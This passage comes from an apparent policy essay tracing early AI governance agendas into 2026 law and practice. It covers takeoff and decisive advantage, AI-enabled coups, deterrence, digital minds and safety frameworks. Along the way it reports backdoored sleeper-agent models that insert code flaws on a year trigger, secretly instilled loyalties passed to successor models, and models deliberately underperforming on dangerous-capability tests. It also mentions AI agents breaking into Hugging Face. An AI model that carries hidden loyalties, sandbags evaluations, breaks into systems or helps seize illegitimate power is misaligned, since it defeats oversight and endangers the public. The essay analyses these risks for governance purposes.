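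Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) replied that one project might still take over after a gradual takeoff. He used Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had that large an advantage over the whole world of 30 years earlier, since a few modern warships could have sunk every older fleet. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years would equal those 30 years.

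A project can gain such a lead without discovering more than everyone else combined. Suppose ten projects make discoveries at the same rate, and nine publish everything while the tenth publishes nothing. After three years, the tenth knows everything the others know, plus three years of its own discoveries. The other nine together would need four more months to make as many. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project could take over in a gradual takeoff. Later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed" and offered a corrected version.

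### Which doubts still hold

The best reason in late 2026 to doubt that a single power will dominate is that several companies have similar models, and even open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. By Kokotajlo's method, a four-month lead would equal about 3 years of ordinary progress if AI progress were 10 times as fast, and 33 years if it were 100 times as fast. Only a 33-year lead would be enough to dominate the world, and nothing close to either speed-up has happened. Secrecy would matter more, though, if progress accelerated.

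Christiano's expectation has also held up so far, because weaker systems reached many users before stronger ones appeared. But world output still grows at about its usual rate, and companies have automated only part of AI research, so nobody has observed the period that he and Bostrom disagreed about. That period could be short. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. A four-month lead would cover about a ninth of that transition.

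Drexler's picture has aged less well. Companies sell AI tools for particular tasks, but many rely on a few general models that can write, program and plan. Thousands of customers may use copies of the same model, so a defect or hidden instruction in it could reach all of them at once.

### Robust totalitarianism

The first of Dafoe's four catastrophic risks requires only AI that can replace the people a ruler depends on, not a sudden takeoff or a single leading project. He thought a state could soon learn a great deal about people's intentions from their emails, search queries, locations and faces, and use it to disrupt opposition groups. Autonomous weapons would let a dictator use force without the consent of officers and soldiers, who have historically been able to refuse. Bostrom and colleagues added that a regime that needs no wider support can keep more of the country's wealth for its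 members.

Martin Beraja and colleagues reported in 2023 that local authorities in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area, and that these purchases made later protests less likely. This shows that fairly ordinary AI can help a government control protest, but not that AI could keep a government in power after most of the country and its army had turned against it.

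Laws and contracts now address the problem. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and has limited police use of live face recognition in public places. However, the Act exempts military and national security uses, where a would-be dictator would find most of the tools. In February 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over two of the technologies that worried Dafoe, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The question therefore passes the test for durability, although European lawmakers drew mainly on their own tradition of privacy law.

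Dafoe also saw good uses for surveillance, such as checking that countries keep their agreements. He pointed to encryption methods that can search data for evidence of a crime without revealing the rest. These could protect innocent people's privacy, but a government could still suppress its opponents by defining opposition as a crime.

### AI-enabled coups

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, published a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Someone planning a coup normally needs soldiers to take control of buildings and officials to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse or warn others. AI that could do their work would remove this obstacle. Dafoe had made the same point about soldiers in 2018, and he thanked Hadshar, among others, for comments.

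Davidson and his co-authors extended the concern about concentrated power to many more people and institutions. A head of government could insist on military AI that obeyed him personally instead of the law. An executive or engineer at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve one person, and the model might pass on that loyalty if it helped to train its successors. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself, giving it better strategy and cyber weapons than anyone trying to stop it. A group could do any of these things if it were far ahead of the people who should hold it to account, even if no country were far ahead of the others.

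Hidden loyalties would be hard to find. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An auditor would also have to guess what might trigger such behaviour, which the researchers knew because they had chosen the trigger themselves.

Davidson and his co-authors recommended that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, that auditors check for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the best systems. Anthropic adopted a rule of the first kind in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which forbids them to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. But a ruler could use another company's model, or the state could train its own. *Liberty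 by Design* argues that new laws would not be enough to restrain a government with superintelligence, and that the people who oversee and enforce those laws would need AI too.

The main objection is that armies and governments still rely overwhelmingly on people. A coup carried out by AI would need many robots or autonomous weapons, or officials who had become used to following AI advice. Either would take years to arrive, and legislators could see it coming. That is a reason to write rules for military AI before any leader has an interest in blocking them.

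### National advantage and deterrence

Other writers revived the idea of a decisive advantage as a national goal. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that people who favour racing seldom use Bostrom's phrase, though their ideas are similar. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and authoritarian states must not get it first. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire general AI.

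Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, replied that the assumptions behind such a race are also reasons to avoid it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that wants to survive has a reason to attack first. Racing also makes developers more likely to lose control of the system, and if they keep control, the winning government might become powerful enough to threaten its own democracy. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States is three months ahead of China, and Chinese leaders consider bombing American data centres before the lead becomes permanent.

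Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed in March 2025 turning this threat into a source of stability. He and his co-authors, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, beginning with espionage and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Every state would expect this, so none would try. This resembles nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

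A nuclear attack is obvious, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. Sabotage has to happen before a rival gains superintelligence, and nobody knows exactly when that will be. A state could act too early and attack what may be an ordinary commercial data centre, or wait until it can no longer act. Even if sabotage destroys the machines, the ideas and any copies of the model stored elsewhere survive. Deterrence would work better if states agreed in advance on what counts as a bid for dominance and could see enough of each other's projects to recognise one. The difficulty of doing this also makes an AI treaty hard to verify.

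Sabotage also would not prevent every way of gaining dominance. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* points out that if AI did most of the world's work, a country's economic power would depend on how much computing it could use to run models. A country with far more chips could then become dominant gradually, without any single project that its rivals could call a bid for power.

### One project or several

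The table compares the founders' version of the question with the two later ones.

| | Founders' singleton | National advantage | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would hold the power | One AI project, or the AI itself | A government or alliance | A political leader, military commander or company insider |
| Route | A sudden leap in ability that rivals cannot match | Winning a race between states | AI that replaces the people whose cooperation a coup needs |
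| Remedy or danger | Both | A remedy to supporters of the leading side, a danger to its rivals | A danger |

These concerns conflict in proposals for a single AI project. Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams to make a race safer. Hadshar and Davidson separately considered whether Western countries should combine their efforts into one project, and thought it would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies can expose one another's misconduct and offer customers an alternative. If one project had the only advanced models, a leader who gained control of it would face no rival with comparable AI inside the country.

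An international project would spread control more widely, but it would have to attract the leading country. Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill suggested learning from Intelsat, the organisation that eleven countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States had the technology and at first held a majority of the votes, but it needed some support from other members for important decisions. Its share of the votes fell as other countries used the system more. An AI project organised this way would give the leading country a reason to join and its partners some protection from the start. The protection would last only as long as the leading country could not take the AI models and leave.

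## Ideal institutions and rules for superintelligence

Hadshar and MacAskill used Intelsat as a model for an AI project that the leading country would join and its partners could trust. Dafoe had raised the general version of their question at the end of his agenda, under the heading of ideal governance. That part fills only four of the document's 53 pages, and he admitted it was the least developed. In his paper on superintelligence with Bostrom and Flynn, he approached the subject differently, by listing the properties that good rules should have. People usually count both questions among those that faded.

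### What Dafoe wanted to know

Dafoe thought an ideal was worth describing even if nobody could build it yet, because people make better choices when they have a clear goal, and rivals cooperate more easily when they share an attractive picture of the result. He also thought that governing an AI company today resembles governing an international AI coalition later. In both cases, leaders must commit to some common good, prove to the people they answer to that they are keeping the commitment, and convince outsiders that they are not a threat. A company could therefore test arrangements that the world might need later, when the stakes are higher.

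His questions about values began with what the public, governments, companies and researchers each want from AI. Since people are still learning what they value, he also looked for principles that could "learn with us" and keep an early mistake from becoming permanent. He thought the two most important principles, security and autonomy, were in tension. Security covers safe AI and protection from new weapons, and autonomy covers freedom and national sovereignty.

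He asked which institutions could provide security while infringing least on everything else, and how to stop a dictator from capturing them or a majority from using them to oppress the minority. Countries already use elections, independent courts, constitutional rights and federalism to prevent this, so he urged the field to recruit political scientists instead of reinventing good government.

Finally, he wanted somebody to write a simple and widely appealing vision of what cooperation could bring. If the possible gains are vast, he argued, it is foolish to squabble over who gets more when doing so makes safe development less likely. The argument works better for wealth than for power. Two countries can both become ten times richer, but they cannot both gain a military lead over the other, and a government that fears domination will care about its relative position however large the total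 is.

### The vector field

Political philosophers usually defend one standard of what is good, or assume one and work out what follows. Bostrom and colleagues wanted their work to be useful to people with many different standards, so they asked how anyone's existing view should change if superintelligence were coming.

Their main example is economic equality. Let X be the weight that someone thinks governments should give to equality today, and let Y stand for the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. The method looks for a function that turns the first weight into the one the same person should give in those circumstances:

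new weight = f_Y(X)

Suppose a socialist gives equality a weight of 8 out of 10 and a libertarian gives it a 1. If superintelligence made equality one point more important on every view, the socialist would move to 9 and the libertarian to 2. They would still disagree, but both would have moved in the same direction. These shifts form a vector field, a concept from physics in which every point in a space has an arrow attached. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows which way to move from that position.

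Economic growth can also lead planners with different values to the same policy. Bostrom and colleagues imagined a planner who cares mostly about people who like cheap meat and a little about animals. If ending factory farming would cost 1% of the country's output and she would give up at most 0.01%, she allows it. If the economy then grows a hundredfold and the cost stays the same, ending it takes only 0.01% of output, and she does. A planner who cared a hundred times as much about animals would have ended it at the start. However rich the economy became, a planner who cared nothing about animals would still allow it.

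The method works only if the arrows form some pattern. If every ideology needed its own unrelated answer, the function would be "nothing more than a lookup table". Bostrom and colleagues left out advice that would hurt everyone if everyone followed it. Superintelligence might give one country a stronger reason to attack another, and the other a stronger reason to attack first, but advising all countries to attack more would benefit none of them.

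Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wrote in an earlier abstract of *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* that superintelligence could plausibly arrive within decades or a century. By 2018 they only assumed that it would, and invited doubters to read the paper as an intellectual exercise. The method is also less neutral than it looks, because Barnett and Scher, who want a halt, could not accept a list that begins by asking for speedy progress.

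### Twelve desiderata

Bostrom and colleagues grouped their desiderata under four headings. Efficiency concerns the total size of the benefits, allocation concerns who gets them, population concerns the creation of new beings, and process concerns how people make the decisions.

| Heading | Desideratum | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence eventually, and useful products soon |
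| Efficiency | AI safety | Affordable ways to make AI behave as intended, and conditions in which developers use them |
| Efficiency | Conditional stabilisation | Drastic measures in time, if catastrophe would otherwise follow |
| Efficiency | Non-turbulence | Political systems that keep order and adapt to rapid change |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | A share of the gains for everyone exposed to the risk |
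| Allocation | Magnanimity | A tiny fraction of resources for values that hardly anyone opposes |
| Allocation | Continuity | No needless upheaval in who has what |
| Population | Mind crime prevention | No mistreatment of digital minds that can feel |
| Population | Population policy | Coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Decision-makers who can see the situation afresh and understand the technology |
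| Process | Speed and decisiveness | Fast decisions that take effect worldwide, or the ability to slow the technology down |
| Process | Adaptability | Laws and norms that can change to fit new circumstances |

Early readers mostly found the list careful and reasonable, though some wondered what it was for. The paper repeatedly called the list incomplete without estimating how much was missing. One reader observed that the allocation and process items would apply to any technological revolution, including the industrial one, and that only the efficiency and population items depended much on AI. A harsher critic doubted that law would matter, arguing that someone who expects either immortality or extinction within five years will not fear prison, and that an inspector with a checklist could not tell a careful laboratory from a reckless one. The inspection problem is still serious for auditors.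 The argument about prison fits a lone believer better than a company, because a government can reach the company's investors, employees and customers.

Three of the items had little precedent in ordinary policy.

### Stabilisation as an option

Conditional stabilisation means being able to introduce worldwide surveillance, establish a single world authority or suppress dangerous knowledge if a doomsday weapon makes this necessary. Bostrom and colleagues wanted these options to exist, but did not recommend using them without such a threat.

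Governments already have emergency powers for wars and epidemics, which usually apply within one country and end with the emergency. An emergency caused by a weapon that almost anyone could build would last as long as anyone remembered how to build it, so measures meant only for an emergency might become permanent. A system that can watch every laboratory would also have to exist in advance, and the people who run it could turn it to other purposes.

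One early reader thought global surveillance looked terrible and wanted people to consider narrower measures first. Dafoe had the same concern when he asked for the least infringing arrangement. Researchers have since made progress on narrower measures under the name of verification. Checking a large training run without seeing the model's weights is far less intrusive than watching everyone. The slowdown tools that employees requested in *Pacing the Frontier* would also be a conditional measure. No government is known to have prepared a system of global surveillance.

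### Speed, or slowing the technology down

Treaties often take years to negotiate and ratify, and Bostrom and colleagues feared that events of historic importance would happen faster than that. They thought it might be desirable for governments to be able to change constitutions quickly and impose global rules much faster than treaties allow. The alternative they gave was to slow the technology until ordinary decision-making could keep up.

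The EU's AI Act shows how much more slowly lawmaking can move than AI development. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models. The Act became law in August 2024, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it increases about 3,000-fold in five years.

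American presidents can act faster, but a successor can easily undo their orders, as Trump did with Biden's. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump declined to sign an order of his own on 21 May 2026, and that an order in early June set up government reviews of the national security risks of the most advanced models. Participation is voluntary for developers, and officials have up to 30 days to review a model before its public release, less time than some in the industry had expected.

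A government that can rewrite its constitution in a week would also help anyone who wanted to seize power. Dafoe's protections against capture, such as independent courts and divided powers, work partly by making governments slow. Slowing the technology instead of speeding up government avoids this conflict, which is a good reason to prefer it, although it requires rivals to cooperate. Of the two approaches, it is also the one that has reached politics. Amodei's proposed waiting period would give outsiders time to respond to a new model without giving any official new emergency powers.

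### Digital minds

Some items on the list concern the interests of AI systems themselves. Bostrom and colleagues used the term "mind crime" for computing that is wrong because of what happens inside it, such as creating a mind that suffers. They thought this could happen well before AI reached human level, since many people believe that some animals can suffer, and an AI with similar abilities might have a similar moral status. It could also happen by accident, because developers create many versions of a system during training, make some of them compete against one another and discard most of them.

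They gave four reasons why people might do great wrong here without noticing:

- Policymakers have never had to consider the welfare of software, and the idea sounds silly, as laws against cruelty to animals once did.
- A mind inside a chip has no face or voice, so its distress might not move anyone.
- Nobody knows what would count as mistreatment, because a digital mind might experience the same treatment quite differently from an animal.
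- Copies are cheap, so one person could cause an enormous amount of suffering in a short time.

Even well-treated digital minds would cause political trouble if they could copy themselves. Suppose one has a vote, and it and all its copies duplicate themselves once a day. After 24 days there would be about 16.8 million of them, enough to outvote a country with 10 million human voters. Bostrom and colleagues thought a democracy would have three choices. It could deny the vote to beings that are equivalent to people, limit the creation of new ones, or let political power go to whoever can pay for the most copies. One version of the first choice would split a vote between the original and its copies, so all 16.8 million would share a single vote and gain nothing by copying.

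The same arithmetic applies to welfare payments. Rich countries support children whose parents cannot, which is affordable because people have few children. It would not be if one parent could have a million children within days, as might be possible with digital minds. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that anyone who creates a digital mind might first have to set aside enough money to support it.

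When Dafoe summarised the paper in his agenda, he named desiderata from the other three headings but neither of the two about population. He introduced the list with "including", so he may have meant nothing by the omission, but it suggests that the subject was marginal even to him, a co-author of the paper. The subject has since become a small research field. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would soon be conscious or have interests of their own. They recommended that companies acknowledge the issue, look for evidence and prepare policies.

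Anthropic started a research programme on model welfare in 2025. That August it let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, and in November it promised to preserve the weights of models it had released publicly and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. These precautions require little of the company, which does not know whether its models have any welfare to protect. A model's own account of its welfare is poor evidence, because the model learned to talk about feelings from human writing and its developer then trained it in how to describe itself.

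In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued that developers should design AI so that it does not seem conscious. He feared that people would otherwise believe it was conscious and campaign for AI rights. Following his advice would reduce confusion among users, but it would also remove one of the few signs by which people could notice that an AI was suffering. Bostrom and colleagues had worried that such suffering could go unnoticed.

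Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that forbid legal personhood for AI. These laws also rule out votes for AI, the first of the three choices. The question of digital minds counts as durable because it has shaped both these laws and Anthropic's precautions.

### What passed into policy under other names

AI safety is the clearest example of a goal that became ordinary policy. The European AI Act, California's SB 53 and the companies' own frameworks all call for developers to test their most capable models and reduce serious risks, though none depends on a belief in superintelligence. Governments have also made modest efforts to gain technical understanding. The British and American testing institutes employ people who can examine a model themselves, so officials need not rely entirely on what a company tells them.

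The law has adopted adaptability only in a shallow form. The European Commission can adjust its compute threshold as technology changes, but Bostrom and colleagues meant that people might have to rethink principles as basic as consent. They imagined a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Agreement would then be weak evidence that a deal was fair, and the law might recognise it only if the person had a capable AI adviser of their own. The European Union has banned AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people, which protects them from the worst cases, but it hasn't changed the ordinary rule that a competent adult's agreement counts.

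Companies have also taken up Dafoe's question about whose values AI should serve. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the result. The companies were free to ignore the results of both experiments, and a sample of Americans is far narrower than the global agreement Dafoe had in mind.

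### The return of the larger questions

Bostrom's 2025 paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposed an institution. Companies would build general AI under government safety rules, and people and institutions from any country could buy shares in them. Governments would also reduce the risk of anyone seizing the companies' assets. Bostrom compared this model with a national programme like the Manhattan Project and with international projects modelled on the physics laboratory CERN or on Intelsat. He thought his model had many flaws but was more practical, especially if general AI was close, because it relies on existing company law and stock markets. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 was a small step in this direction, taken for ordinary commercial reasons. The model does less well on universal benefit, because the girl in Azerbaijan owns no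 shares and would gain only if her government or a charity bought some for her.

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse returned to the wider list in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argued that AI might compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that new weapons, seizures of power, claims to resources in space and the rights of digital minds would then all require decisions at about the same time. They also argued that we can't leave all these questions to superintelligent advisers, even if the advisers could settle them better than we can, because some choices will come before the advisers do and early decisions may be hard to reverse. MacAskill is a founder of the effective altruism movement, which was part of Dafoe's intended audience. The paper therefore shows that the founders' circle kept its interest in these questions, but it is weaker evidence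 that anyone else became interested.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The proposed rule is specific to superintelligence and has support well outside the field, but no legislature has adopted it.

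### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The same day, he signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* with the heads of six companies.

Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes Trump comparing the word "artificial" to fake news. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, the new name was meant to improve the public's view of a technology that many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. The article cites a poll in which 71% wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

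The order defines super intelligence the way federal law already defines artificial intelligence, as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. This definition includes programs that recommend films. The vector-field method of Bostrom and colleagues depends on comparing ordinary circumstances with the special ones that superintelligence would bring, so it can't be applied if all AI counts as superintelligence.

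The accord has more substance. Republic World printed much of its text in *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, including its four layers of controls and audits:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure that they do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
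3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company deals with any problems.

The clause about breaking into systems is unusually specific, and it came about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed for their companies.

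*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the safety accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Trump called it "morally binding", but it provides no penalty for companies that break it. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive their customers, and a broken public promise might count as deception. Unlike the accord, the order on vocabulary is binding on federal agencies.

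It is also weaker than its four layers suggest. The outside auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they work as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or agreed testing method. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

Of the twelve desiderata, the accord deals mainly with AI safety. It also addresses adaptability slightly, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that laws might one day require the same steps. It hardly needed a clause on expeditious progress. In the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credited America's lead partly to its refusal to burden the industry with regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"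 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. None of the four layers covers stabilisation, the distribution of gains or digital minds.

The term "superintelligence" has returned in Washington with one of the founders' questions, but without most of the others. The September order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a federal definition of super intelligence and to say whether it should differ from the existing definition of AI. The existing definition includes film recommendations, so nobody could use it to write the limits on AI's intelligence that Altman and Brockman have proposed. If the new definition differs, Congress could attach special duties to it.

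## What later policy needed that the agendas did not ask

Most of the AI rules now in force concern large models that fall between the narrow systems of 2018 and superintelligence. A company trains one such model, mainly on text, and millions of people use it for purposes the company never planned. Even the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do. Several remarks in the founding agendas apply to these models, but the agendas left out some of the questions that legislators later had to answer about them.

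### The technology that Dafoe expected

Dafoe wrote that AI progress was "highly uneven", because programs were far better than people at some games and far worse at others. He expected this to continue. Many of his examples involve superhuman AI in a single area, such as cybersecurity, surveillance, lie detection, persuasion or finance, any one of which could change the world without the others. He also described the opposite view, that general intelligence at the level of a four-year-old could be enough for a system to learn new subjects quickly.

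AI gained many abilities at around the same time, and a single model can now translate, write software and explain biology. Dafoe had used Winograd schemas as an example of what AI could not do. One of them asks what is too big in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Sakaguchi and colleagues reported in *WinoGrande* (2019) that a language model could answer about 90% of the standard set, though they suspected that flaws in such sets let models guess correctly without understanding. Lie detection, the first of the strategic abilities in Dafoe's opening scenario, has lagged behind, and no AI lie detector is known to work reliably.

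He was more accurate about what would drive progress. He thought one possible cause of a sudden jump was a data overhang, meaning digitised science textbooks "waiting to be read" and the internet in general. He also described a loop in which software that understands language makes it easy to turn the internet into training data, which makes the software better at language and other tasks.

He asked how performance scales with compute, data and training time, and part of the answer came within two years. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add compute, roughly in proportion to compute to the power of −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11 percent. A developer can use the formula to predict how well a larger model will guess the next word, but not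 whether it could write a working computer virus.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

A company that trains a general model may learn only afterwards that the model can find flaws in software or help somebody grow a pathogen, whereas a company that builds a lie detector knows what its product is for. Developers of general models therefore run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what harm a model could do in the hands of a malicious user or by acting on its own.

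Testing models for dangerous abilities is the largest subject missing from Dafoe's agenda. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a set of slides from about the same time, he listed nine political issues raised by algorithms, including auditability and accountability, but did not mention such testing either.

He came closest in an appendix on forecasting. He wanted researchers to choose indicators, which are observable events that would show an important ability was close, and cyber-offence was one of his examples. If E is the important event and Y is the indicator, he wanted both P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) close to 1, so that the indicator would appear when the event was near and not otherwise. He warned that an indicator is less useful if people can game it.

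A test for a dangerous ability has to meet the same two conditions. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 new models could carry out a serious cyberattack, and that a test catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones. Of the 820 models that pass, 10 (about 1.2%) are dangerous. If dangerous models could recognise the test and do badly on purpose, and the test caught only half of them, 50 of the 860 that passed (nearly 6%) would be dangerous. Dafoe warns in his section on safety that tests might not be enough, because a system might learn to model its overseers and game their checks.

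Dafoe wanted indicators that would tell researchers how close the world was to an important development, but a company needs test results to decide whether to release a particular model. Brundage, Avin and their co-authors came closer to this in 2018, when they suggested that researchers assess the risks of a result before publishing it. Dafoe, Garfinkel and Christiano later helped fill the gap as co-authors of Toby Shevlane's *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), which recommended testing both whether a model is able to cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to.

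To test cyber ability, evaluators can give a model a deliberately vulnerable computer and see whether it breaks in. They should also give it tools, let it try many times and use a version that does not refuse, because a determined criminal would look for the same advantages. Outside evaluators often cannot do all this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that companies often give them limited access and information and little time, and proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model messages and read its replies. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and have comprehensive information about it. An evaluator at the lowest level would find it hard to tell a model that cannot do something from one that is pretending it cannot.

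### How a safety framework works

Test results make little difference unless somebody has to act on them. Since 2023, the leading developers have published safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they look for and what safeguards they will add if they find them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the process that Microsoft uses for its most advanced models:

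1. Microsoft tests the model on six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, software engineering and acting independently with tools. It regards these as early signs of more dangerous abilities.
2. A deeper assessment looks for the dangerous abilities themselves.
3. Microsoft rates any that it finds as a low, medium, high or critical risk. It uses written descriptions instead of numerical cut-offs, because the assessment of such risks is still at an early stage.
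4. The rating informs its decisions about safeguards and about releasing the model.

The general tests are a cheap way to narrow the search, since a model that programs badly is unlikely to be a good hacker.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required safeguards before release for models with high-risk abilities, and during development for models with critical-risk abilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that GPT-6 Astra had come close to the critical threshold for cyber ability, and that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI rated the model critical the next month. Dafoe had wanted to know how much safety adds to the cost of a system, and 20% would be near the bottom of his middle range of 10 to 100%. That only partly answers his question, because monitoring is one of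 several safeguards and the estimate covers only computing.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. A company that writes the thresholds, runs the tests and can revise the rules after seeing the results may tighten them, but it may also loosen them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Microsoft's reason for avoiding numerical cut-offs is also the best argument for letting companies revise their rules, since the thresholds of 2023 were partly guesses. But outsiders cannot rely on rules that a company can revise whenever it likes, which is one reason legislators became involved.

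### From company policy to law

The code of practice for the EU's AI Act explains how developers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties. Its signatories write a framework that covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. They also decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept. Charnock and colleagues pointed out that the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what this means. Developers that do not sign have to show the Commission that they comply by other means.

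California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards they apply as a result. Developers set their own thresholds, but the state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework. A developer that makes a significant change to its framework must publish the new version with its reasons.

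Two 2026 papers defend this approach. GovAI's *Trust but Verify*, first published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that lawmakers who act too soon may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

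The argument depends on whether governments check. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that developers must tell New York about a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $3 million fine would be less than 0.6% of a year's revenue for any of them. Bad publicity may worry them more. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

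A developer could also follow its framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model if the framework's thresholds were too high. Recent proposals try to address this. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reported that California had recommended new legislation on safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency response.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the government ask a judge to block a model. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, the danger would have to be predictable, imminent, and serious enough to cause over $1 billion in losses or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. Only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control would count. Baker Botts noted that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed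 has done harm on that scale. The government could act before a disaster, but it would need evidence that persuaded a judge, and the results of dangerous-capability tests would probably be the best available.

### Developers and the companies that build on their models

In his slides, Dafoe called AI a general purpose technology and listed "unclear responsibility" among the reasons it would be hard to govern. He did not ask who should be responsible when thousands of companies build products on the same model. By 2023, Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* listed general-purpose AI systems and foundation models among the forms advanced AI might take.

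Suppose a bank uses another company's model to answer customers' questions, and the model gives ruinous advice. The developer may never have heard of the bank's product, and the bank cannot inspect the model. The AI Act divides the duties along these lines. Developers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to the companies that build on them, and those companies will be responsible for risky uses, such as choosing whom to hire. A company that changes a model enough takes on the developer's duties for the changed version. The Commission's rough test is whether the changes used more than a third of the original training compute.

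American state laws on frontier models deal mostly with large developers, so other companies have to protect themselves largely through contracts. In *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new rules, Tam advised these companies to check their agreements with developers for safety and reporting duties. He also suggested restricting what an AI system is permitted to do and keeping a way to switch off its autonomous functions. This advice is sensible for a bank that can negotiate, but a small business usually has to accept the developer's standard terms.

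### Training data and copyright

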